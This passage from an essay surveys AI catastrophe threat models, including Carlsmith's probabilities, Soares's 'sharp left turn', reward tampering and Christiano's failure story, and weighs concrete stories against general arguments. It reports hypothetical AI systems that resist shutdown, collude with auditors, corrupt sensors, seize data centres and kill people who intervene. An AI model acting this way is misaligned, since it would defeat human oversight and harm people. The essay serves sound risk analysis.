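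He also expects to see many of the problems coming. Researchers can already work on supervising systems that are hard to follow and on understanding what happens inside them. He admits that methods developed on systems too weak to take over will have to work on systems that could, and that a system might behave well until it is able to take over. In the same interview, he said that abilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot because it depends on small details of late training. That would make early warnings less useful, and he thinks companies whose safety case depends on a model's good motives should check each new model before release.

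Shah doesn't take much comfort from how helpful current models are, because his original worry was about systems whose arguments people can't follow, and he says those don't exist yet. He is also unimpressed by most examples of models scheming. He thinks they look more like a model playing an incompetent science-fiction villain, or acting on values that might be good.

A reader of *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a repost of the transcript, thought these views should have made Shah more pessimistic. The reader argued that if current models are too limited to show the dangerous behaviour, AI may have to change fundamentally before it becomes transformative, and today's successful methods may no longer work after that change. Another reader answered with Shah's description of his team's strategy. The team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, tries to be ready for the problems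 it expects in that time, and would consider slowing down or pausing development if it weren't ready.

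## The case for arguments that do not depend on how AGI is built

One reader of Byrnes's threat model praised it but expected sceptics to reply that nobody will build AGI that way, so there is no serious problem. The reader thought much of the argument would apply to other designs and wanted someone to spell that out. Any story tied to a single route to AGI is open to the same objection. Shah partly avoided it by replacing real training with a crude search, and other researchers have tried to leave the route out altogether.

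A little probability explains the attraction. Suppose that people will reach AGI by one of several routes, that *p*₁ is the probability of the first route, and that *c*₁ is the chance of catastrophe if they take it. Then

P(catastrophe) = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

If an argument establishes that the chance is 10 percent on every route, the total is 10 percent, however likely each route is. The total stays the same if the most likely route turns out to be a dead end, whereas a story about that route alone would no longer apply.

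How much a remedy helps, though, depends on how AGI is built. If a remedy removes a fraction *r*₁ of the danger on the first route, *r*₂ on the second and so on, it lowers the total by *p*₁*c*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂*r*₂ + …, and the values of *r* usually differ. A better reward may help a lot with a system that learns from reward, but it does nothing for one that only imitates people. So people who want complete stories can grant that the danger is general and still object that, unless the route is specified, nobody can tell whether a remedy fits the system people will build.

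Some arguments assume very little. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) relies on the power that people gain by developing AI and on the history of quick increases in human power. It makes no assumptions about goals, agents or how fast AI improves, and it is meant to apply even to a world of emulated human minds. No discovery about neural networks could refute this argument, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide which kind of network to build.

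### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes an argument that does not depend on how AGI is built, and sets it out in steps that people can dispute one by one. Carlsmith starts from the idea that building agents much more intelligent than people is playing with fire, whether the agents are artificial or biological. He doesn't rely on the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of how AI develops. He worries that a powerful agent might actively resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

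His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could gain from power over people. He assigns each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
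| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
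| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he put in low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. A version with three premises also came to about 5 percent (65% × 35% × 20%), but by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

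The third and fifth premises, both at 40 percent, lower the overall probability most. On the third, he thought that penalizing visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. A system would pretend to be aligned only if it had a particular set of incentives, and people will be watching for such pretence. But a company might misjudge a very profitable system, or release it despite knowing the risk because its rivals would. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human control.

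Byrnes's agent and Cotra's Alex could both satisfy these premises. If language models did not lead to AGI, Carlsmith would have to change some numbers but could keep the argument. The DeepMind team's *Threat Model Literature Review* counts this breadth as a strength, and adds that the premises help people find out where they disagree.

Other critics thought that the list of premises made the risk look too small. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complained that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid catastrophe, when he should ask how they could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. In his view, most possible outcomes are ruinous and people survive only by steering a narrow course between them. If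 he is right, the argument doesn't need to pick out one path to disaster. But Garfinkel's point about airplane windows applies to outcomes as well as designs, because people don't choose among outcomes at random, even if most of the possible ones are bad.

The DeepMind reviewers wanted an account of how anyone would arrive at a system with Carlsmith's three properties. They noted that he says little to support his 65 percent estimate for the first premise, which he took from forecasts he doesn't discuss. How the system is built matters even more to his third premise. He expects trouble partly because machine learning searches for systems that score well, and engineers don't directly control what those systems aim at. That reason is specific to one way of building AI, so his 40 percent estimate for the third premise should fall if engineers could write the aims in directly.

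How AGI is built also affects the remedies. Carlsmith considers giving systems only short-term aims, but he thinks that nobody knows how to do this reliably and that companies have strong incentives not to. Shah's later point about short training tasks suggests instead that training might produce short-term aims without anyone intending it. Judging between these views requires knowing how companies train their systems, which the six premises don't specify.

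### Arguments from the finished system

A researcher can also start with the finished AGI and argue that any system of that kind will go wrong. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. He expects some team's AI to be able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without training for its most skilled feats, much as people reached the moon without evolving to be rocket engineers. He calls this leap in ability the "sharp left turn".

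He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game and doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities leap ahead. It still avoids fooling itself in new situations, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because that would now get in the way of its plans.

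Soares compares good thinking to a well that many systems slide into. Systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning from very different tasks, because those lessons have a simple logic behind them, as arithmetic does. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force that pulls a system's goals toward the ones people want. His main evidence is evolution, which Cotra also cites. When people became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected them for, they kept eating for enjoyment rather than for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

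The reviewers thought the argument relied too heavily on this one case, because engineers, unlike evolution, can try to produce lasting goals, look for failures and train against them. The reviewers also relayed Ngo's suggestion that AI might become good at thinking before it pursues goals, which would give people a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent. They had seen little sign of sudden leaps in machine learning, though they accepted that Soares wouldn't expect any yet.

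That last concession makes the argument hard to test. Soares says that a language model's good answers to moral questions would hardly count against him. He admits that people who are sceptical now may remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels and only hopes to recognize them.

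Soares's argument gives safety researchers a demanding test for any technique: whether it will still work after a leap in ability. But the answer may depend on how people train the system. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* compares Soares's claim that capabilities generalize farther than alignment with the opposite claim, and attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomous or closely supervised the AI is. People have many chances to renew an AI's good behaviour if they check and correct it at every stage, but few if it teaches itself for years. Soares doesn't specify how the system is trained, so a developer can't tell from his argument which case to prepare for.

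Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make a narrower claim about an idealized agent that learns what its goal is from what it observes. Suppose, to use the reviewers' example, that engineers reward an agent for keeping a room at the right temperature. Let *T* be the temperature of the room and *S* the reading on the sensor. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways:

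reward = *f*(*T*)  or  reward = *f*(*S*)

While the sensor works, *S* equals *T* and both explanations fit. The agent could test them by holding a lamp to the sensor, so that *S* rises and *T* hardly changes. The reward will follow *S* because it comes from the sensor. Experiments can therefore refute the explanation that reward depends on the room, but no experiment can refute the explanation that it depends on the reading. An agent that has learned that its reward depends on the reading has a reason to take control of the sensor and keep everyone else away from it.

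This is the wireheading that Byrnes also feared. Cohen and colleagues derive it from assumptions that they state openly:

1. The agent plans over the long term, in an unknown environment, to achieve a goal.
2. It can identify possible goals at least as well as a person can.
3. It seeks knowledge rationally when it is uncertain.
4. It has no strong built-in bias toward the goal people meant over the goal of receiving the signal.
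5. It can find out cheaply which of the two is right.
6. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
7. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions are that the agent can probably find a way to secure its reward and can probably defeat people who try to stop it. They turn a tampered sensor into a catastrophe. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. According to the reviewers, the paper accepts that each assumption can be contested but argues that nobody has clear grounds to be confident that they are false. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe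 is likely.

The reviewers liked the explicit assumptions but thought the argument still implicitly assumed something about how AGI is developed, because it concerns agents that try to maximize reward. An agent might instead have learned to want something that coincided with reward in training. The paper also exempts supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct answers. Developers train chatbots using both prediction and rewards, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

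The paper's discussion of remedies also shows that whether its warning applies depends on how AGI is built. One remedy is imitation learning, in which a system copies people instead of earning reward. Another is quantilization, in which a system picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about both, but a company that chose imitation would be avoiding the danger by building a different kind of system.

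### The Production Web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the same story several times and deliberately varies who does what. In the first telling, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that it soon replaces most managers, and firms that refuse it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mainly with one another and form what Critch calls the production web. One of them builds software that does engineering too. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

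People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Harm to consumers is hard to prove in court. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the firms and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

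| Version | What software takes over first | How people lose track |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs | Firms switch to digital currencies and leave auditors no paper trail |
| Engineering first | Programmers' jobs | The same |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Banks automate too, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind |
| Flash economy | Deal-making | Everything happens within a few years, too fast for governments to organize |

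In the fast version, which is more detailed, a company releases free bargaining software on the first day, and by the end of the first year one automated organization is building 100,000 free houses a day. It gives some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. In the second year, factories that build more factories start to cover the Earth. The ending is the same as in the slower versions.

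These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because slower producers lose business to faster ones. Companies may automate management before or after engineering, but competition eventually leads them to automate both. The same idea applies to two countries that threaten each other with annihilation. If one country's warning system malfunctions, a war can start whether machines or people make the final decision.

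Critch concludes that making one company's AI safe may achieve little, because another company will take over its part in the process. As with the friends, it may even be easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold back one member. So besides giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction, he suggests weakening the pressure to compete and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He considers both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary.

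Commenters objected that the catastrophe would not happen if each system did what its owners wanted. A firm could be fully automated and as efficient as any rival without selling the drinking water its shareholders need. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Critch replied that the central problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, so both alignment and cooperation matter.

As the objection points out, Critch changes which job goes first, what the banks do and how fast it all happens, but in every version the firms' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that someone tuned for productive business. That is a development model, and the catastrophe depends on it. The versions also end alike because Critch wrote them that way. They are good illustrations of what a robust process would look like, but they can't establish that the economy is one.

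Less competition would probably help in every version, which is an advantage over a remedy for one kind of network. But Critch says more work is needed to find out what level of competition is tolerable. Advocates of complete stories would add that the answer depends on the technology, because firms can safely compete much harder if they can check what their systems aim at.

### Assuming the worst

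*AI Neorealism* (2022) names several kinds of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, a seizure of power by AI, and a slow economic squeeze in which people sell off nearly everything through harmless-looking deals. It starts from an assumption close to the worst case instead of listing every failure and finding a way to make each less likely. Many different systems could get the same top score in training, and the paper assumes that training will, by bad luck, produce whichever of them is most dangerous for humanity.

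Let *F* be the set of all systems that get the top score. If any system in *F* is dangerous, the engineer should assume that training will produce it. A robot that puts urgent parcels first and one that puts parcels with red labels first score equally well in the training warehouse, so the engineer has to prepare for whichever would do more damage elsewhere. The engineer can then change the training objective until every system in *F* is safe, for example by making the top score depend on a guarantee that the system will shut down within a set time.

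This is close to the practice in computer security of assuming the worst about an attacker. It lets researchers ignore the disputed question of which network, among those that behave equally well, training will favour. Hubinger's argument about deception depended on that question, and the answer might change suddenly as networks grow. The assumption is workable because even a very dangerous system can't use facts it has no way of knowing, and a designer may keep facts about the real world from it.

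This stance assumes less about how AGI is built than the other arguments do, though it still assumes that people will produce AGI by optimizing it for a training objective. Its drawback is that it rules out easy remedies that might work. Adding more varied training data, for instance, helps only if networks tend to learn sensible lessons from it, and no one who takes this stance can count on that. If real networks do have this tendency, developers could spend years on guarantees they didn't need. *AI Neorealism* also requires that enough of the people who decide about AI prefer the safe strategy to what they would otherwise do. Their preference depends on what their rivals can build without such guarantees, and therefore on how AGI is built.

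### Lists and taxonomies

Other people try to list everything that could go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo and Wei Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* is one such list. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger one, a database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

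The compilers classify each risk by its cause and by the kind of harm. The cause covers whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is released. The kinds of harm fall into seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination and scams to environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems.

A list like this includes risks that a storyteller can easily miss. The stories about Alex and the production web, for example, would not remind a reader of privacy leaks. A grid can also expose gaps, such as the two empty cells in DeepMind's. A list also gives people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues found that researchers, companies and policymakers mean different problems by the same word and also have several names for one problem, which makes it harder for them to respond together.

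But a list leaves out how one thing leads to another. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the production web would fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, loss of human agency and multi-agent risks. Those four entries don't show that in Critch's story competition comes first and makes the other three worse. The page also puts reward hacking and goal misgeneralization in one subdomain, as possible sources of AI systems that pursue their own goals. That is reasonable for a catalogue of harms, but it hides from an engineer that the cleaning robot and the parcel robot need different remedies.

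Some compilers have started to include pathways again. A framework by Chin, added to the database in December 2025, traces concrete pathways for six risks, including sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

A count of entries also doesn't measure likelihood, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed experts for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 subdomains each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

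That figure measures something different from Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070, although it sounds far more alarming. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified, since it cost about $160 billion by the figure Carlsmith cites. One also can't add up the 18 estimates, because one disaster could belong to several subdomains. The survey can help a government decide where to look first, but it doesn't show whether any of these harms would grow into something people couldn't recover from.

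Shorter taxonomies sort risks by who or what is at fault. In 2025 Google DeepMind divided the risks from AGI into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse means a person directs an AI system to do harm, and a mistake is harm the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault, as in the production web.

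In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do harmful things autonomously. After that instruction, events look much the same as if the systems had chosen the harmful aim themselves.

Much of the technical work is the same too. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour needs many of the same tools as one that monitors its users. A system that hides its aims until the right moment resembles one where somebody has planted a backdoor, since certain inputs make both behave completely differently. A secret message from one AI system that leads another to misbehave is like a jailbreak, in which a person words a request to get round a system's safeguards.

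For governments, Ngo thinks it matters more who is involved and how powerful they are. States have built some of the worst bioweapons, though people who cite bioweapons as an example of misuse often imagine terrorists with a freely available model. States will also have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone who worries mainly about states might want more open models, to help with defence. Similarly, a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas poses a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo therefore uses the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Most of the time, he says, outsiders don't need to know which of them is in charge.

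Ngo is right about much of the defence, since a power company can protect its network from intruders without knowing whether a person or a program sent them. But prevention has to address how the trouble starts, which his proposal leaves out. If people start it, an AI company can check who its customers are and refuse some of them. Those checks would not be enough if the trouble starts in training, because the company could refuse every criminal and still sell a system with the wrong aim.

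## Does detail make a story better or worse?

An author who describes how an AI catastrophe starts has to supply details, and each one could be wrong. Christiano gave this as his first reason when Neel Nanda asked him, in the April 2021 question thread, why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could end in catastrophe.

Christiano offered several guesses about why people don't write more concrete stories. They expect anything concrete to be wrong, so they write something vaguer that might be true. They don't see what a finished story would be for, and most are more excited about other plans for reducing the risk. Any story written in a reasonable time will also contain mistakes that are obvious to someone with the right background. Christiano called this very demoralizing, especially for authors who expect critics to use the mistakes against their whole view. Stories are also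 hard and slow to write. Many of the people most interested in the future of AI expected a very sudden takeoff, which leaves less to tell, and they may have felt that others had already told most of it.

Nanda was surprised that anyone doubted that a story was useful. He thought that threat models often motivated researchers' plans, and that different threat models led to different research. For example, someone who fears a world run by AI systems that nobody understands would do different work from someone who fears a utility maximizer with a slightly wrong objective. He asked whether he had misread his colleagues, or whether Christiano meant that a vague intuition about how AI goes wrong was enough.

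Christiano replied that his doubts were mostly about fleshing out one story, not about the expectations most researchers already have on separate questions. So he didn't deny that research depends on what people expect of AI.

### Christiano's own story

Christiano had nevertheless published a story that same month, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" refers to flaws in the training signal. The systems in the story learn exactly what their training rewards, which is making things look good to people.

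In one threat-model story, machine learning takes over factories, finance and weapons design so quickly that people can judge the systems only by results. The early failures are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine.

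People respond sensibly each time. They penalize advisers for fraud discovered later, correct the audited figures and check the city by satellite. The systems then learn to make sure nothing looks wrong the next year either. People add more cameras and audit the auditors, until machines are building and running the whole monitoring system. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with reports that everything is perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

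Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. He expected alignment to be easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the three were independent, 0.1 to 0.8 percent of futures (0.1³ to 0.2³) would be as extreme on all of them. They are not independent, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but the story is still far from what he mainly expected. He chose it partly because he cared about flawed training signals and wanted a simple story about them.

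He then considered changes to the details. He thought it hardly mattered how much the systems relied on planning or deduction. If they had some arbitrary aim of their own, they would only need to keep people from taking back the resources they controlled, rather than fool every sensor, and the failure would usually come sooner. He thought speed mattered much more. In the story, the world takes about three years to go from slightly weird to completely transformed. If it took far longer, people would have time to solve the problems. He also suspected that real societies would fall into chaos much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere, and thought that story was worth writing too.

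Christiano called his story the latest in a long line of gradually improving ones, and thought it very plausible that working on them would change his views about alignment. He used the stories to help him think, and they could do that even if none of them came true. Others have since written similar stories. The posts collected under *Threat Models (AI)* include two from June 2023 with "A Failure Story" or "Another Failure Story" in their titles, and a 2026 narrative, "The Dawn of AI Scheming", that takes about an hour to read.

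### The conjunction rule

A basic rule of probability explains why a concrete story is almost certainly wrong. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Every future in which both happen is a future in which B happens, so adding A can never make the total more probable. To find the probability of a story with many steps, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps, taking each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Ten steps at 80 percent each give

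0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. The author can be fairly confident of every step and should still expect the story as a whole to fail.

| Number of steps | Each 80% likely | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students were judging how well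 each description fit Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to choose between bets, in case the students had taken "probable" in a looser, everyday sense. In a version of the Linda question with an imaginary $10 prize, 56 percent still picked the worse bet. In a dice game, 125 students played for a real $25, and 65 percent of them bet on a sequence that could come up only if a shorter sequence they could have chosen came up too. Training helped somewhat. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake when rating the statements about Linda.

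A motive can have the same effect as a fitting description. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. In one group, 23 percent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. For another group, the experimenters added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, and the figure rose to 50 percent.

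The experiments on forecasts come closest to stories about AI. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students, and 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw an outcome either alone or with a possible cause.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
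|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

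Yudkowsky used these results to criticize futurists in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He gives the example of a story in which humanity descends into a war fought with nanotechnology after China refuses to abide by an arms agreement, and asks how the storyteller knows it will be China. He wants readers to ask that question about each detail separately, because evidence for one part of a story doesn't support the rest.

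He also proposed measuring "absurdity" in bits, with each bit halving the probability. A claim worth one bit and a claim worth four add up to five bits, or a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. He thought people took something like an average instead, so that adding a plausible detail made an implausible claim seem more likely. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers to think of a favourite futurist and count the details.

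One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the forecasters who read about Poland could reasonably give a higher figure, because they had learned of a way for relations to break down that the other group may never have considered. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. If the people who saw only the outcome set their figure too low because they hadn't imagined how it could happen, the story brought the Poland group closer to the truth. This explanation doesn't work for the Linda problem, because there the same people compared both statements.

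### One story out of many

An author could answer Yudkowsky's question about China by saying that another country would do just as well. The story is then one example from a large class, and readers can infer little about how likely the class is from the story's low probability.

Suppose a story has eight incidental details, and each could go four ways without changing the ending. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 versions. If there is a 20 percent chance that one of them happens, and all are equally likely, each has a probability of about 1 in 330,000. A critic who proves that the published version will not happen has ruled out only one of them. By the conjunction rule, the whole class of versions is at least as probable as any story in it, but the rule sets no upper limit on the probability of the class.

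But the 20 percent in this example is an assumption, and no single story can establish it. The reply also works only if the details are incidental. If the catastrophe requires one particular country to behave in one particular way, the class may contain little besides the story. Christiano's discussion of variations usefully separates details that he thinks a reader can change freely, such as how much the systems plan, from those the ending depends on, such as the speed of change. This is his judgement, and he doesn't write the other versions. He also deliberately picked a story far from what he expected, so it's a poor guide to what a typical failure would look like.

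### Shared causes and other routes

Multiplying steps can also make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. Suppose that somebody considers ten steps separately and gives each a probability of 80 percent. The steps may all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether alignment is hard. Say there is a 75 percent chance that it is, and that each step is then 96 percent likely, compared with 32 percent if alignment is easy. Each step still comes to 80 percent overall, since 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.8. But the probability that all ten happen is

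0.75 × 0.96¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.32¹⁰ ≈ 0.50,

which is nearly five times the 11 percent that simple multiplication gives. Carlsmith's six-premise calculation avoids this error in principle, because he judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In practice this is hard to do. Someone who has just supposed four alarming things ought to imagine a world in which the fifth is less surprising, and may instead go on judging it from the world they know.

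There may also be other routes to the same catastrophe. If a ten-step story has a probability of 11 percent, and five other independent routes have 5 percent each, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 31 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to neglect outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, people underrate the chance that a careful plan will fail, even when failure is as probable as success, because success follows from a series of likely steps and so makes a better story than many unlikely ways to fail.

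The rule therefore also applies to reassuring stories. If keeping AI safe requires ten independent precautions to all work, and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the plan fails 40 percent of the time. If any one of the ten is enough, the plan almost never fails. Much of the dispute between Soares and more optimistic researchers is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. The conjunction rule can't settle it, because one must first know whether survival or ruin requires many things to go a particular way.

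### Finding the gaps

Garfinkel had argued that writing a case down exposes its gaps, and a reader soon found one in Christiano's story. The reader asked why no inspection system reported the plot to seize the cameras to earn a large reward. The abstract argument about flawed measurements doesn't include inspectors, so it wouldn't prompt this question. Christiano replied that the plot would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every possible catch. He added that this was one of the big ways the story was gloomier than his usual view.

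Another reader asked what protected people from propaganda written by AI. Christiano imagined that automated systems would screen most messages and warn the recipient of their intended effect. The reader couldn't see how a filter would tell an honest conversation from a patient attempt by somebody's AI assistant to convert the recipient. The reader also feared that if people relied on such filters, moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. A researcher could take up either question without believing that the story will happen.

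The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, does the same with proposed remedies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* advises anyone with a policy for AGI to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. It has since presented its own recommendation as a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An author learns more from failing to write such a scenario than from succeeding, because an author who wants a policy to work can always supply helpful details.

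### Planning without a forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that don't depend on anyone's story being right. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, gradually and under human control, and they contrast this with the view that superintelligence is close. They doubt that evidence will reconcile the two camps, so they ask what governments should do in the meantime.

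They don't think compromise will work. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power, which they consider a serious danger if AI is a normal technology. Making AI widely available has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. They also reject weighing the outcomes by probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for AI catastrophe. Forecasters rely on personal judgement instead, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

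A small example shows why that matters. Suppose that a restriction on AI is worth 10 if superintelligence is near and −5 if it isn't, while a scheme for reporting accidents is worth 2 either way. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence is near, the restriction is the better choice when

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 2,

which means when *p* is above about 47 percent. People whose estimates run from 1 to 90 percent will never agree on the restriction, but they can all support the reporting scheme.

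Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Most of these policies build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples of these "no regret" policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and help for software developers who defend against attacks. However, they also cautiously recommend promoting competition and open models, although they admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation doesn't follow from their own rule and makes sense only to someone who already thinks a superintelligence unlikely.

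When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered the lack of concrete scenarios a defect of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the team's worldview. They think AI's effects on society depend on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. They write that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots encourage had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They would rather have institutions that react quickly than ones that rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

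The two sides also disagree about what counts as a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research might settle it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because its risk depends on how events unfold.

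The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the distinction doesn't hold up, because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. It compares the argument to early 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions, and it argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if safety were certain. This is a good argument against ignoring a risk because it is speculative, but it has less force against the "no regret" policies, which are meant to help whether or not the risk is real.

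Despite their opposite pictures of the future, the two teams later found that they agreed on a good deal of policy. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly support independent audits, more openness from AI companies and more expertise in government, and they say that current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons or data centres. But the *AI 2027* team expects every safeguard except alignment to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman. If they are right, a policy that is harmless in every future can still do far too little in the one where people most need it.

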